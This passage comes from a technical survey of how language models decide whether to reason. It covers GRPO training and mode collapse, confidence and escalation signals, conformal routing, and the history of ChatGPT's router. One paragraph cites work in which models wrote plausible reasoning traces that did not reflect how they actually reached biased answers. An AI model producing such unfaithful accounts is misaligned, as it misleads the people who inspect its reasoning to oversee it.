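| Reasoned | 0.8 (right) | +0.49 | 0.8 (right) | −1 |
| Reasoned | 0.8 (right) | +0.49 | 0.8 (right) | −1 |

On question A, the advantages of the direct replies add up to a negative number, so the model becomes more likely to reason. On question B, all four replies are right and the model becomes more likely to answer directly, as the designer wants. But the advantages on question B are large for such a small difference in reward. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is only 0.1, so dividing by the standard deviation gives two correct replies an advantage of −1. A smaller γ would give the same −1, because the standard deviation would shrink with it. Thinkless, by Fang and colleagues,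 subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because the division can introduce bias when questions differ in difficulty.

### Why training collapses into one mode

Models trained this way often end up always reasoning or never reasoning, which researchers call *mode collapse*. One cause is the length of the replies. In the version of GRPO that Fang and colleagues analyse, each reply's update is an average over its tokens. The mode token therefore has a weight of 1/101 in a direct reply with 100 other tokens and 1/2,001 in a reasoned reply with 2,000 others, which is about 20 times less. As a result, nearly all of the training signal goes into how the model answers rather than whether it reasons.

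The other cause is feedback. If direct answers happen to earn slightly more reward early in training, the model produces more of them, and later groups contain fewer reasoned replies to compare them with. Once every reply in a group is direct, the group contains no information about whether reasoning would have done better. The reverse can happen if reasoned replies earn more early on.

The two causes reinforce each other. When almost all replies are direct, the rare reasoned reply that succeeds where the others fail gets a large advantage, but its mode token has a very small weight. The model can therefore stop reasoning altogether much faster than it can start again.

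Thinkless takes the mode token out of the average and gives it a fixed weight of 1/1,000. It averages the remaining tokens in a separate term, so the choice of mode no longer has less influence when the reasoning is longer.

### Remedies from 2026

In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) also treat the mode token separately. They trained models to answer questions about documents and charts, and with ordinary GRPO the model soon stopped reasoning altogether. Their remedy gives the mode token its own reward, based on the *entropy* of the choice between modes. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 1 when both modes are equally likely, about 0.47 when one has a probability of 90%, and 0 when one is certain to be chosen. Early in training the reward favours high entropy, so the model keeps trying both modes. Later it favours low entropy, so the model settles on one mode for each kind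 of question. A further factor favours the mode that was more accurate on the given question.

The reward schedule clearly affected when the model reasoned. A model rewarded for uncertainty throughout training reasoned on 76% of ChartQA, an easy set of chart questions, but on only 48% of the much harder OCR-Reasoning. A model rewarded for certainty throughout stopped reasoning altogether, and its accuracy on the hard set fell to 18.7%. A model switched from the first reward to the second reasoned on 24% of the easy questions and 62% of the hard ones, with accuracies of 89.1% and 26.5% respectively.

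Wang and colleagues also ran the finished model with its mode fixed, which separates the value of choosing from the value of the extra training. On OCR-Reasoning, the model scored 21.7% when it always answered directly and 26.1% when it always reasoned, so reasoning on a random 62% of the questions would have scored about 24.4%. Letting the model choose scored about two points higher. On all eight benchmarks, the model's own choice matched or beat the better fixed mode, though never by more than 1.4 points. The design does include one human judgement about difficulty, because the reward pushes the model towards reasoning when both modes have low accuracy on a training question, even if reasoning gains nothing.

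A more direct remedy is to measure the gain from reasoning during training. *Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model several times in each mode on every training question and takes the difference between the two success rates. The model earns an extra reward for reasoning if reasoning is clearly better, and for answering directly if direct answers are both reliable and clearly better. Otherwise it gets no extra reward. The method also penalises a mode that the model overuses within a batch of questions. Running both modes adds to the compute needed for training, but it provides an estimate of the left-hand side of the decision rule.

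On 11 tasks with images, a 4-billion-parameter Switch-Reasoner scored 71.6 overall and reasoned on 52% of questions. A similar model trained to always reason scored 70.7, and one trained to always answer directly scored 65.0. Without the comparison on each question, Switch-Reasoner scored 70.8 and reasoned on 86% of questions, so the comparison seems to have helped mainly by reducing unnecessary reasoning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the comparison added only 0.2 points, and the model reasoned slightly more often. In mathematics, both sizes scored nearly five points below the models that always reasoned, but they made up for it on general questions about images.

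In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) address the problem on question B, where correct reasoning received a negative advantage. They compute advantages from correctness alone, then add a small bonus to correct direct replies. All four replies to question B would start with an advantage of zero, and only the direct ones would receive the bonus. The model still learns to prefer short replies, but training never penalizes a correct reasoned one. They also adjust the weights of long and short replies and multiply the mode token's weight by ten. Without the multiplication, the share of direct answers hardly changed during training.

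They compared their method with AdaptThink, Thinkless and RouteLLM, an outside router that chooses between a reasoning model and a direct one. The table gives average changes over three maths collections, relative to a model that always reasons.

| Method | 1.5B model: accuracy | Tokens | 7B model: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | −16.6 points | −70.9% | −31.6 points | −70.1% |
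| RouteLLM | −4.3 | −25.4% | −6.8 | −24.4% |
| Thinkless | −1.5 | −32.6% | −0.5 | −41.6% |
| AdaptThink | +0.9 | −38.3% | 0.0 | −39.9% |
| Advantage shaping | +3.7 | −40.6% | +3.6 | −43.9% |

All three trained choosers did better than the router on both measures. However, reinforcement learning also improved the replies they chose between, while RouteLLM used models that lacked this training. At the larger size, the router still scored 88.2% on MATH-500, about ten points above a random mix of its two modes with the same number of tokens. The table is therefore good evidence for training the model and the choice together, but weaker evidence that the model would choose better than an outside router if both had the same answers to choose from.

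In *Ada-RS*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) filter the training examples and leave the training algorithm unchanged. Their model, based on Qwen3-8B, handles simulated online-shopping requests by calling tools such as product search. For each request, they collect several replies and score each one, giving a point for a correct call and subtracting a penalty for every sentence of reasoning. The penalty is larger on requests that most of the replies get right. They then keep mainly pairs of replies whose scores differ widely, and train the model to prefer the better reply in each pair.

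The resulting model made 89.2% of its calls correctly with 88 tokens on average, about 80% fewer than the original model with reasoning on. It reasoned on only 6% of requests, and the low token counts imply about 15 tokens of reasoning each time. It therefore behaves much like a model that never reasons and has learned to give better direct answers, so its results are weak evidence that it can choose well when to reason. Filtering alone did not prevent collapse either. When Ge and colleagues removed a second training term that has the model imitate the better reply, the model reasoned on every request and its accuracy fell to 63.8%. In a version that uses a variant of GRPO, cutting the penalty for reasoning to a fifth raised the share of requests with reasoning from 4% to 94% and lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 73.4%.

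### An objection from the user's side

Lai and Nissim (2026), in *TACLer*, object that letting a model decide for itself restricts its users. A user may want to see long reasoning even on a simple problem, to check the answer, understand how the model reached it or learn the method. They trained a small maths model in both modes and let the user choose between them.

After this training, the two modes were almost equally accurate. On MATH500, the model scored 88.4% with reasoning and 88.2% without, using 3,010 and 2,532 tokens respectively. On AIME 2024, it scored 42.1% and 39.6%. Its direct mode was also more accurate than an AdaptThink model built from the same starting point, which scored 86.0% on MATH500 and 34.8% on AIME 2024. If training can bring the two modes this close, choosing between them can add little accuracy. However, the "direct" replies are long enough to contain full solutions,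 so the model has partly moved its reasoning from one part of the reply to another.

### What Claude decides and what the user controls

Anthropic offers this approach as *adaptive thinking*, using "thinking" to mean reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking* documentation, Claude decides on each request whether to reason and how much. It may answer a simple factual question without reasoning, while it reasons more about a multi-step maths problem or a difficult bug. Claude can also reason between tool calls, using results that are unavailable to a router that reads only the original request.

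Amazon's guide to running Anthropic's models on its cloud lists Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 among the models that support adaptive thinking. Amazon also claims that this feature reliably outperforms reasoning with a fixed token budget. Both companies say the decision depends on the complexity of the request. Anthropic adds that Claude judges whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer, which is closer to the decision rule.

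The user's main control is the effort level, which Anthropic recommends for setting the depth of reasoning wherever adaptive thinking is available. It works like the penalty on reasoning in AdaptThink or Thinkless, except that the user can change it without retraining the model. Claude always reasons at the two highest levels, "max" and "xhigh", and almost always at "high", the default. It regularly skips reasoning on simple requests only at "medium" and "low".

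Users can also tell Claude when to reason. They can instruct it to reason only when doing so would clearly improve the answer, which applies to the whole conversation, or discourage reasoning on a single message with a phrase such as "Answer directly without deliberating". This partly answers Lai and Nissim's objection, since a user can ask for reasoning on an easy question. But Claude may not follow these requests, and Anthropic describes even the effort level as "soft guidance". The exact wording can change how well an instruction works, so the company recommends adjusting effort first.

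Anthropic can store its processing of earlier messages and reuse it, but not if the effort level changes partway through a conversation. The company therefore advises customers to keep one level for each conversation and to use written instructions for the messages that need more or less reasoning. It also tells them to run a sample of their own requests with and without such instructions, and to compare how often Claude reasons, how many tokens it writes, how long it takes and how good the answers are.

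## The view that a first attempt shows whether to reason

Escalation puts off the choice until the model has tried to answer directly. The case for it is that an attempt contains information that the question doesn't. If a model answers the apples question twice and gets 27 and 9, at least one answer is wrong, however easy the question looks. If it writes a program, the operator can run it to see whether it works. The attempt also depends on the model, so changing models doesn't require retraining a router. If the attempt passes the check, it becomes the answer, so its tokens aren't wasted.

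### Signals from a single answer

Before writing each token, a model gives every token on its list a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters show how undecided it is, and *answer-token entropy* is the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. If four options have probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is 0.24. At 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 1.85, close to the maximum of 2. *Complexity-aware fine-tuning* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2025) reports a ranking score of 0.73 for this signal, which means that a question the model gets wrong has higher entropy than one it gets right about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper uses the signal to decide which training examples should include reasoning, but a router could use it too.

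Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, compared four other signals. The *margin* is the gap between the two highest probabilities. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. It equals 1 for a completely certain answer and rises with doubt. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. The last signal is a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes when asked how confident it is. If confidence falls below a threshold, the model answers again with reasoning.

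They tested the signals on seven collections of questions and used a tenth of the data to set each threshold, allowing accuracy to fall by at most one point. The table shows one of the best signals for each model. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Model | Signal | Questions that got reasoning | Tokens saved per question (saving if always direct) | Accuracy change | Change for a random mix with the same saving |
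|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Margin | 68% | 65 (483) | −0.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | P(True) | 74% | 171 (879) | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 91% | 87 (1,265) | −0.7 | −1.5 |

All three beat the random mix, but no signal worked for every model. P(True) was often worse than random on GPT-OSS-20B, and models' written confidence was nearly useless because maintaining accuracy required reasoning on at least 98% of questions. The savings were also smaller than the number of skipped questions suggests. GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the possible tokens, probably because it was most confident on questions where its reasoning would have been short.

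### Several drafts, partial answers and outside tests

A model can also answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, group the answers that mean the same thing and compute the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers are 9 and three are 27, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Their router uses this signal to decide when to escalate to a larger model, but it works the same way for deciding when to reason.

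They also tested whether the attempts contained information that the question did not. On artificial arithmetic problems, a rule that counted digits and operations in the question predicted the small model's mistakes as well as the attempts did. On GSM8K, the attempts predicted mistakes much better than a difficulty measure taken from the worked solutions, which would not be available to a real router. An attempt can therefore be more informative than the question, but a comparison like this is needed to find out whether it is.

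Software can also monitor an answer as the model writes it, computing the entropy at each token and turning reasoning on when it rises or when the model writes a hesitant word such as "wait". HRBench tests switching partway through an answer, and a later section gives its results. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) instead uses uncertainty partway through to stop reasoning early. The system first makes a direct choice among the given options. A small predictor then uses the model's internal numbers and its confidence in that choice to estimate the chance that reasoning will correct the answer, minus the chance that it will spoil a right one. This difference is the gain in the decision rule. If reasoning starts, the system periodically checks the model's current probabilities for the options and stops once they are concentrated enough.

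On 768 questions, the system scored 84.4% with an average of 525 output tokens. Direct answers scored 71.0%. Reasoning on every question, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, scored 85.6% and used an average of 1,023. Randomly mixing direct answers and reasoning to average 525 tokens would have scored about 78%.

The most independent signal comes from outside the model. A *unit test* runs a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known, so it can expose a mistake even when the model was confident. It catches only the mistakes its inputs trigger, and most questions people ask have no such test.

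### When escalation saves money

Suppose that a share e of all questions escalates. Every question needs a direct attempt and the escalated ones need reasoning as well, so the average cost is

c_direct + e × c_reason

Always reasoning costs c_reason. Escalation is cheaper when c_direct + e × c_reason < c_reason, which rearranges to

e < 1 − c_direct / c_reason

In the invented example, where a direct answer takes 100 tokens and reasoning takes 2,000, escalation uses fewer tokens than always reasoning as long as fewer than 95% of questions escalate. If the longer option takes only 2.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one, the limit is 60%. That can happen when the shorter option is itself a lower effort level, a case that a later section covers with measured results.

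Drawing k drafts multiplies the cost of the first attempt by k. With two drafts, the limits on the share of questions that can escalate fall from 95% to 90% and from 60% to 20%. Pishehvar and colleagues derive the same condition and calculate that, with ten drafts and 30% of questions escalating, the method saves only if the larger option costs more than 14.3 times as much as one draft. Their GSM8K models differ about twelvefold in size. If cost is proportional to size, ten drafts would save only if fewer than about 17% of questions escalated.

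Whether escalation stays accurate depends on the check. In the invented example, 370 of the 1,000 direct answers are wrong, and reasoning corrects 200 of them.

| Policy | Questions escalated | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 0% | 100 | 63.0% |
| Always reasoning | – | 2,000 | 80.0% |
| Escalation, perfect check | 37.0% | 840 | 83.0% |
| Escalation, check accepts 30% of wrong answers | 25.9% | 618 | 77.0% |
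| Same check, also rejects 10% of right answers | 32.2% | 744 | 76.7% |

A perfect check matches the oracle router's accuracy but uses 840 tokens per question instead of 480, mostly because it also escalates the 170 questions that reasoning can't solve. If the check accepts a fraction *a* of the wrong answers, spread evenly, accuracy falls by *a* × 20 points, because 20% of the questions are ones that only reasoning gets right. Accepting 30% of wrong answers lowers accuracy by six points. Above 15%, escalation is less accurate than always reasoning, though it may still be worth using because it uses far fewer tokens. Rejecting right answers mainly wastes tokens.

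### DART: escalating when two drafts disagree

*DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has a hybrid model write two drafts with reasoning off, each up to 1,024 tokens long in the Qwen3-8B runs. DART returns the final answer if both drafts agree on it, and otherwise has the model answer again with reasoning on. This first stage needs no training, labelled questions or access to the model's probabilities.

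In the second stage, DART sets a limit on how long the model may reason. It averages the entropy over all the tokens in both drafts, then predicts the number of reasoning tokens needed from a curve fitted to how many earlier questions needed. The prediction never falls as entropy rises, and DART multiplies it by 1.5 as a safety margin. When the model reaches the limit, the software ends the reasoning and prompts the model for the answer. Lee and colleagues fitted the curve on 100 problems, 71 of which also appear in their MATH-500 test, so the limits might fit new questions less well.

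They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on mathematics through its developer's paid service. These are some of the results:

| Model | Test | Always direct | Always reasoning | DART | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 76.6% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | OlympiadBench | 49.8% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 82.2% | 86.2% | 88.5% | 69% |
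| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MATH-500 | 84.8% | 88.4% | 92.6% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OlympiadBench | 63.6% | 66.1% | 69.1% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | HumanEval (164 programming tasks) | 79.9% | 72.6% | 95.1% | 63% |

DART matched or beat the accuracy of always reasoning in 13 of 14 combinations of model and test, while using 32–73% fewer reasoning tokens. For Qwen3-8B, neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. With models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, DART scored 2.0 to 7.5 points below always reasoning on MATH-500.

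The last column leaves out the drafts. When Lee and colleagues counted every token that Qwen3-8B wrote, the saving fell from 67% to 35% on MATH-500 and from 45% to 9% on OlympiadBench. A random mix with the same token totals would have scored about 81% and 68%, so DART was seven points better on MATH-500 and between one and two points better on OlympiadBench. The drafts and final answers on MATH-500 averaged about 1,700 tokens per question. The escalated questions used about 7,900 reasoning tokens each, while always reasoning averaged 5,343 over all questions. The c_reason in the cost formula should therefore be the average for escalated questions, which can be well above the overall average.

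The programming results are harder to interpret because DART accepts a program only if both drafts pass the task's tests, and the same tests then grade the answer. Every accepted program is therefore graded correct. When Lee and colleagues gave DART only half of each HumanEval task's tests, between 92.5% and 98.1% of accepted programs passed the full set, and overall accuracy fell by at most 3.7 points. These figures are a fairer estimate for a programmer whose tests cover only part of what the program must do.

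### Choosing a confidence threshold

A threshold such as 90% is easiest to interpret if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A common correction divides the log-probabilities by a number T, the *temperature*, and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 95% and 5% become 81% and 19%. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that escalates uncertain decisions, picks the T that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a set of examples. It then uses the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of the accepted decisions are wrong.

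An operator can also derive the threshold from costs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for agents that can pass work to a stronger one. Once the first attempt is finished, the agent should escalate when

confidence < q − γ/L

where q is the chance that the costly option is right, γ is its cost and L is the loss from a wrong answer. If reasoning is right 80% of the time, uses 8 cents' worth of tokens and a wrong answer loses $1, the threshold is 72%. This is the decision rule again, except that the direct attempt no longer counts as a cost because the model has already made it.

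In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) use a fixed probability threshold of 90% to decide whether a model should reason. The model chooses among listed options, for example when deciding whether to approve a request. It first computes the probability of each option without writing any text. If the top option has a probability of at least 90%, the model returns it. Otherwise it reasons for up to 4,096 tokens, computes the probabilities again, and averages the two sets, giving the first a weight of 25% and the second 75%.

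In one example, a company's policy sends requests to a human reviewer if the data are under a legal hold, unless the request covers fewer than 100 records. The request covered eight. The 27-billion-parameter model first assigned a 57% probability to sending it to a reviewer and 41% to approving it, so it reasoned for 159 tokens, found the exception and raised the probability of approval to 99.5%. The weighted average probability was 85% for approval, the correct decision.

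On 7,800 decisions of this kind, the model answered 39% directly and was right on 96% of them. On the other 61%, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 mistakes and introducing 94. Overall accuracy rose from about 72% to 94%. A program generated the questions, and many depend on a small calculation or exception, which favours reasoning. On more varied questions, the gain at the same threshold was only 2.5 points.

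### Conformal prediction in CP-Router

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives a set of plausible answers instead of one, designed to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of this set to decide whether a question needs reasoning.

Suppose the chosen rate is 90% and we have 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each question's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.70. For a new question, the set contains every option that would score 0.70 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 30%.

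This works because a new question from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones. There is a 90% chance that its right answer scores no higher than the 90th old score, in which case the set includes that answer. If a question's options have probabilities of 85%, 10%, 3% and 2%, the set contains one option and CP-Router returns the direct answer. If the probabilities are 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, the set contains two options and CP-Router sends the question to a reasoning model.

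The guarantee covers all questions together, and doesn't apply separately to those that CP-Router answers directly. If 60% of questions get a set of one and all the misses fall among them, one in six of the direct answers could be wrong while the 90% guarantee still holds. Su and colleagues also try several rates, rather than fixing one beforehand, and keep the one that gives the most varied set sizes and a balanced split between sets of one and larger sets. They choose it using the test questions, without looking at the answers, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. A live service would have to choose the rate using earlier questions.

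In six tests with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a reasoning model built from the same family, CP-Router used 7–23% fewer tokens than always reasoning, and accuracy changed by −1.7 to +0.7 points. On elementary mathematics it scored 92.4% with 22.8% fewer tokens, while random routing that saved 19.8% scored 84.4%. A plain threshold of 70% on the top option's probability did almost as well, scoring 92.1% and saving 20.8%. But on four of the other tests, that threshold saved less than 4%. The conformal method therefore seems to help mainly by adjusting the threshold to each set of questions.

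### Confident wrong answers

All the signals that come from the model can miss errors, because the model can be wrong without showing any doubt. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B made 59 errors with DART on MATH-500, and in 36 of them both drafts gave the same wrong answer. Requiring a third matching draft would reduce these 36 errors to about 24, but more questions would escalate. Reasoning would get some of these questions wrong too, so accepting the drafts did not always lower accuracy. An oracle choosing between the two modes would have got only 15 more questions right than DART did.

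Agreement between drafts means much less on multiple-choice questions, where there are few wrong answers to pick. If a model gives 60% probability to one wrong option, two drafts will both pick it 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues found almost no relation between draft agreement and the accuracy of reasoning on two of three multiple-choice tests, and only a weak one on the third. They exclude such questions from DART's intended use.

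In a small trial, asking Qwen3-8B to check its own drafts did not help much. It rejected only 22.2% of its wrong drafts, along with 15.9% of its right ones. At these rates, escalation in the invented example would reach 67.0%, compared with 66.3% for a random mix that uses the same number of tokens.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem if a model gives wrong answers with high enough confidence. Zhuang and colleagues looked for thresholds at which at most 5% of the accepted final answers would be wrong. Such thresholds could accept about half of the answers from their two larger models but only 2% from the 4-billion-parameter model, because too many of its direct answers were both highly confident and wrong. Routing can also make a threshold set beforehand unreliable. For 11 of 12 models, stated confidence overstated accuracy more for answers that had passed through an escalation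 rule than for answers to unselected questions. Zhuang and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating on the output of the whole system.

Low confidence helps to estimate p_direct but is little help in estimating p_reason. Studies of escalation between models show this limitation. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for one type of error, passing any share of the least confident cases to the next model lowered accuracy. In *JevCascade* (2026), choosing questions by confidence did not beat random choice on every dataset. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows mathematically that the advantage over random escalation depends on how well the confidence score predicts the success of both models. The score should be low where the first model fails and the second succeeds. Even with imperfect scores, escalating between two models was on average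 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than using a single model across the study's five benchmarks.

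## The view that one setting should serve every question

Routers, trained choosers and escalation all need an estimate of how much reasoning would help with a question. The fourth view avoids the estimate by treating every question alike. Some supporters would have the model always reason, but shorten the reasoning to save money. Others prefer a fixed default, usually a quick one, that the user can change.

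### What a fixed setting needs

The decision rule still applies, but it uses averages over the whole workload instead of the probabilities for one question. In the invented example, reasoning on all 1,000 questions raises accuracy from 63% to 80% and adds an average of 1,900 tokens per question. At $40 per million tokens, those tokens cost 7.6 cents per question, so always reasoning is better than always answering directly if a right answer is worth more than about 45 cents.

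An operator can measure these averages with little data. Running 300 questions in both modes would measure the 17-point gain to within about five points, while Route to Reason's predictors needed about 5,000 questions. When a new model arrives, the operator only has to repeat the small test.

A fixed setting also makes the system's behaviour easier to predict. A developer who sees a bad answer already knows which mode the model used. If that mode is reasoning, there is also no risk that a classifier will misread a question's wording and send it to direct mode. If a router in the example sent 30% of the questions to direct mode at random, accuracy would fall from 80% to 74.9%. The bill is harder to predict, because a model that always reasons may write a few hundred tokens for one question and tens of thousands for another.

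### Always reasoning, at a lower price

OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models that always reason, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The economic argument for using one on every question is that a router saves less money as reasoning gets cheaper. In the example, always reasoning uses 2,000 tokens per question and the oracle router uses 480, a difference of about 6 cents. If a developer cut reasoning to 480 tokens without losing accuracy, always reasoning would cost as much as the oracle router does now. The oracle router would then use 176 tokens, and the difference would shrink to about 1.2 cents.

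AdaptThink gives some support to this argument, since most of its saving on MMLU came from shortening the reasoning and not from skipping it.

Developers can also shorten the wait. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 can start its answer in ChatGPT while it is still reasoning and add further findings as it reaches them.

Reasoning every time also leaves a written trace for every answer, which people can inspect. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the traces of two hybrid models to classify the models' failures by cause, which they could not have done with bare multiple-choice answers. A visible plan can also help users steer the model as it works. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show its plan first so that the user can redirect it before the answer is finished.

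A reasoning trace is not always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, cite earlier work in which models wrote plausible justifications for answers that came from a bias. Anyone who runs an open model can at least read all of its reasoning, but OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens from its customers.

### ChatGPT's router

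ChatGPT has tried both routing and a default that users can change. Before GPT-5, its users picked a model from a menu, and few picked one that reasoned. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 7% of subscribers to the paid Plus plan and under 1% of free users had used a reasoning model each day. These figures are a serious problem for any default that relies on users to change it.

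OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its system card describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent, such as "think hard about this" in a prompt. OpenAI continuously trained it on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

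Of the signals used to train a router, only measured correctness relates directly to how much reasoning helps. People may switch models or prefer a response because of its speed or tone, so a router trained on their behaviour also learns those preferences. OpenAI already planned to merge the fast model and the reasoning model into one.

After the launch, users posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in maths and geography, and complained that they could no longer choose older models. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports Altman's explanation that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of a day and that, as a result, GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Altman also promised to change the point at which the router switched between models, and to show users which model had answered.

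The complaints may have had causes other than the breakdown. Axios noted that the fast model was a much smaller advance than the reasoning model, so even a working router would have disappointed people whose questions went to the fast one. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Fortune (2025) that the router might sometimes send parts of one query to different models, but could not confirm this. The news site The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon restored manual control, letting users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

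In the post that Willison quotes, Altman said that the share of users who used reasoning models each day had risen to 7% for free users and 24% for Plus subscribers. These figures count anyone who used reasoning at least once in a day, so the share of questions answered with reasoning could have been much lower. Plus subscribers could also select the reasoning model themselves, so the router may not explain all of their increase. Still, the rise among free users suggests that automatic switching brought reasoning to many people who would not have looked for it in a menu.

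OpenAI also used the router for safety, sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. On October 3, 2025, it began sending them to the fast model instead, for a quicker reply. According to OpenAI's model release notes, an update had made the fast model's direct answers as good as the reasoning model's in these conversations.

### Why OpenAI removed it

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Their questions now went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice".

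The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises other reasons reported by WIRED. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved. The Decoder adds that reasoning costs OpenAI more, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change mainly as a way to save money.

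These reasons are compatible. Reasoning made free users wait longer and cost OpenAI money for tokens, and both the delay and the expense raise λ in the decision rule. The claim about daily use rests on one anonymous source. None of these accounts reports how often the router chose the right model, so its removal is evidence about expense and users' patience, but only weak evidence about how well it matched models to questions.

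Both news sites also present the removal as ending the special treatment of distressed users, but according to OpenAI's own notes, that change came in October, two months earlier.

### How ChatGPT chooses now

Paying users kept the router for another nine months. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider that sets how much ChatGPT reasons, and gave free users a "Think" button. The same model now produced both quick and reasoned replies for subscribers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that a higher setting should feel like the same model taking more time, without a change of tone or style.

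On September 14, 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro users as well, except for safety purposes. The table shows the arrangement in late 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

| Plan | How a question gets more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user selects Think |
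| Plus | The user selects Medium or High instead of Instant |
| Pro | The user selects Medium, High, Extra High or Pro |
| Business | The user selects a level, or ChatGPT adds reasoning automatically while Instant is on; a setting controls this |
| Enterprise and Edu | The user selects a level; Instant no longer switches by itself, except possibly in workspaces with special medical routing |

On most plans, ChatGPT stays at one reasoning level until the user changes it. After GPT-6 came out in October, OpenAI told Plus and Pro users that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change the level, although the 2025 router had taken such requests into account.

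This arrangement leaves routing to the user, who has some advantages over a classifier. Users know how much a right answer matters and how long they are willing to wait. They can also read the quick answer and ask for more reasoning if it looks wrong. But they may not recognise a confident mistake, and judging by the figures from before GPT-5, many will probably never use the control.

A fixed level is also predictable only if the company that maintains it keeps it the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking levels because users preferred faster replies. The update accidentally lowered the "Extended" level too, so anyone who had chosen it got less reasoning until OpenAI restored it on February 4.

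### When reasoning makes answers worse

When a model always reasons, the written steps can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and lower prices would not solve this problem.

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks, such as recognising faces, when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models similar tasks in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. In one, a model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did with direct answers. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference, but asking GPT-4o to reason lowered its accuracy too. On three other tasks where verbal thinking hurts people, however, reasoning left the models' accuracy unchanged or raised it.

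In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned longer. Some were very easy counting questions surrounded by irrelevant details. The Claude models of the time became more distracted with longer reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions but tended to rely too much on a question's resemblance to a familiar problem.

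Reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on requests with constraints, such as a required format. Accuracy generally fell when the models reasoned first, apparently because the reasoning drew their attention away from the constraints.

Liu, Gema and their colleagues looked for tasks that would expose harm, so their results show that it can happen but not how often. To measure how often it happens, we need the same model to answer ordinary questions with and without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested two hybrid models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, this way on 6,828 multiple-choice science questions.

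| Direct answer | With reasoning | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.3% | 62.6% |
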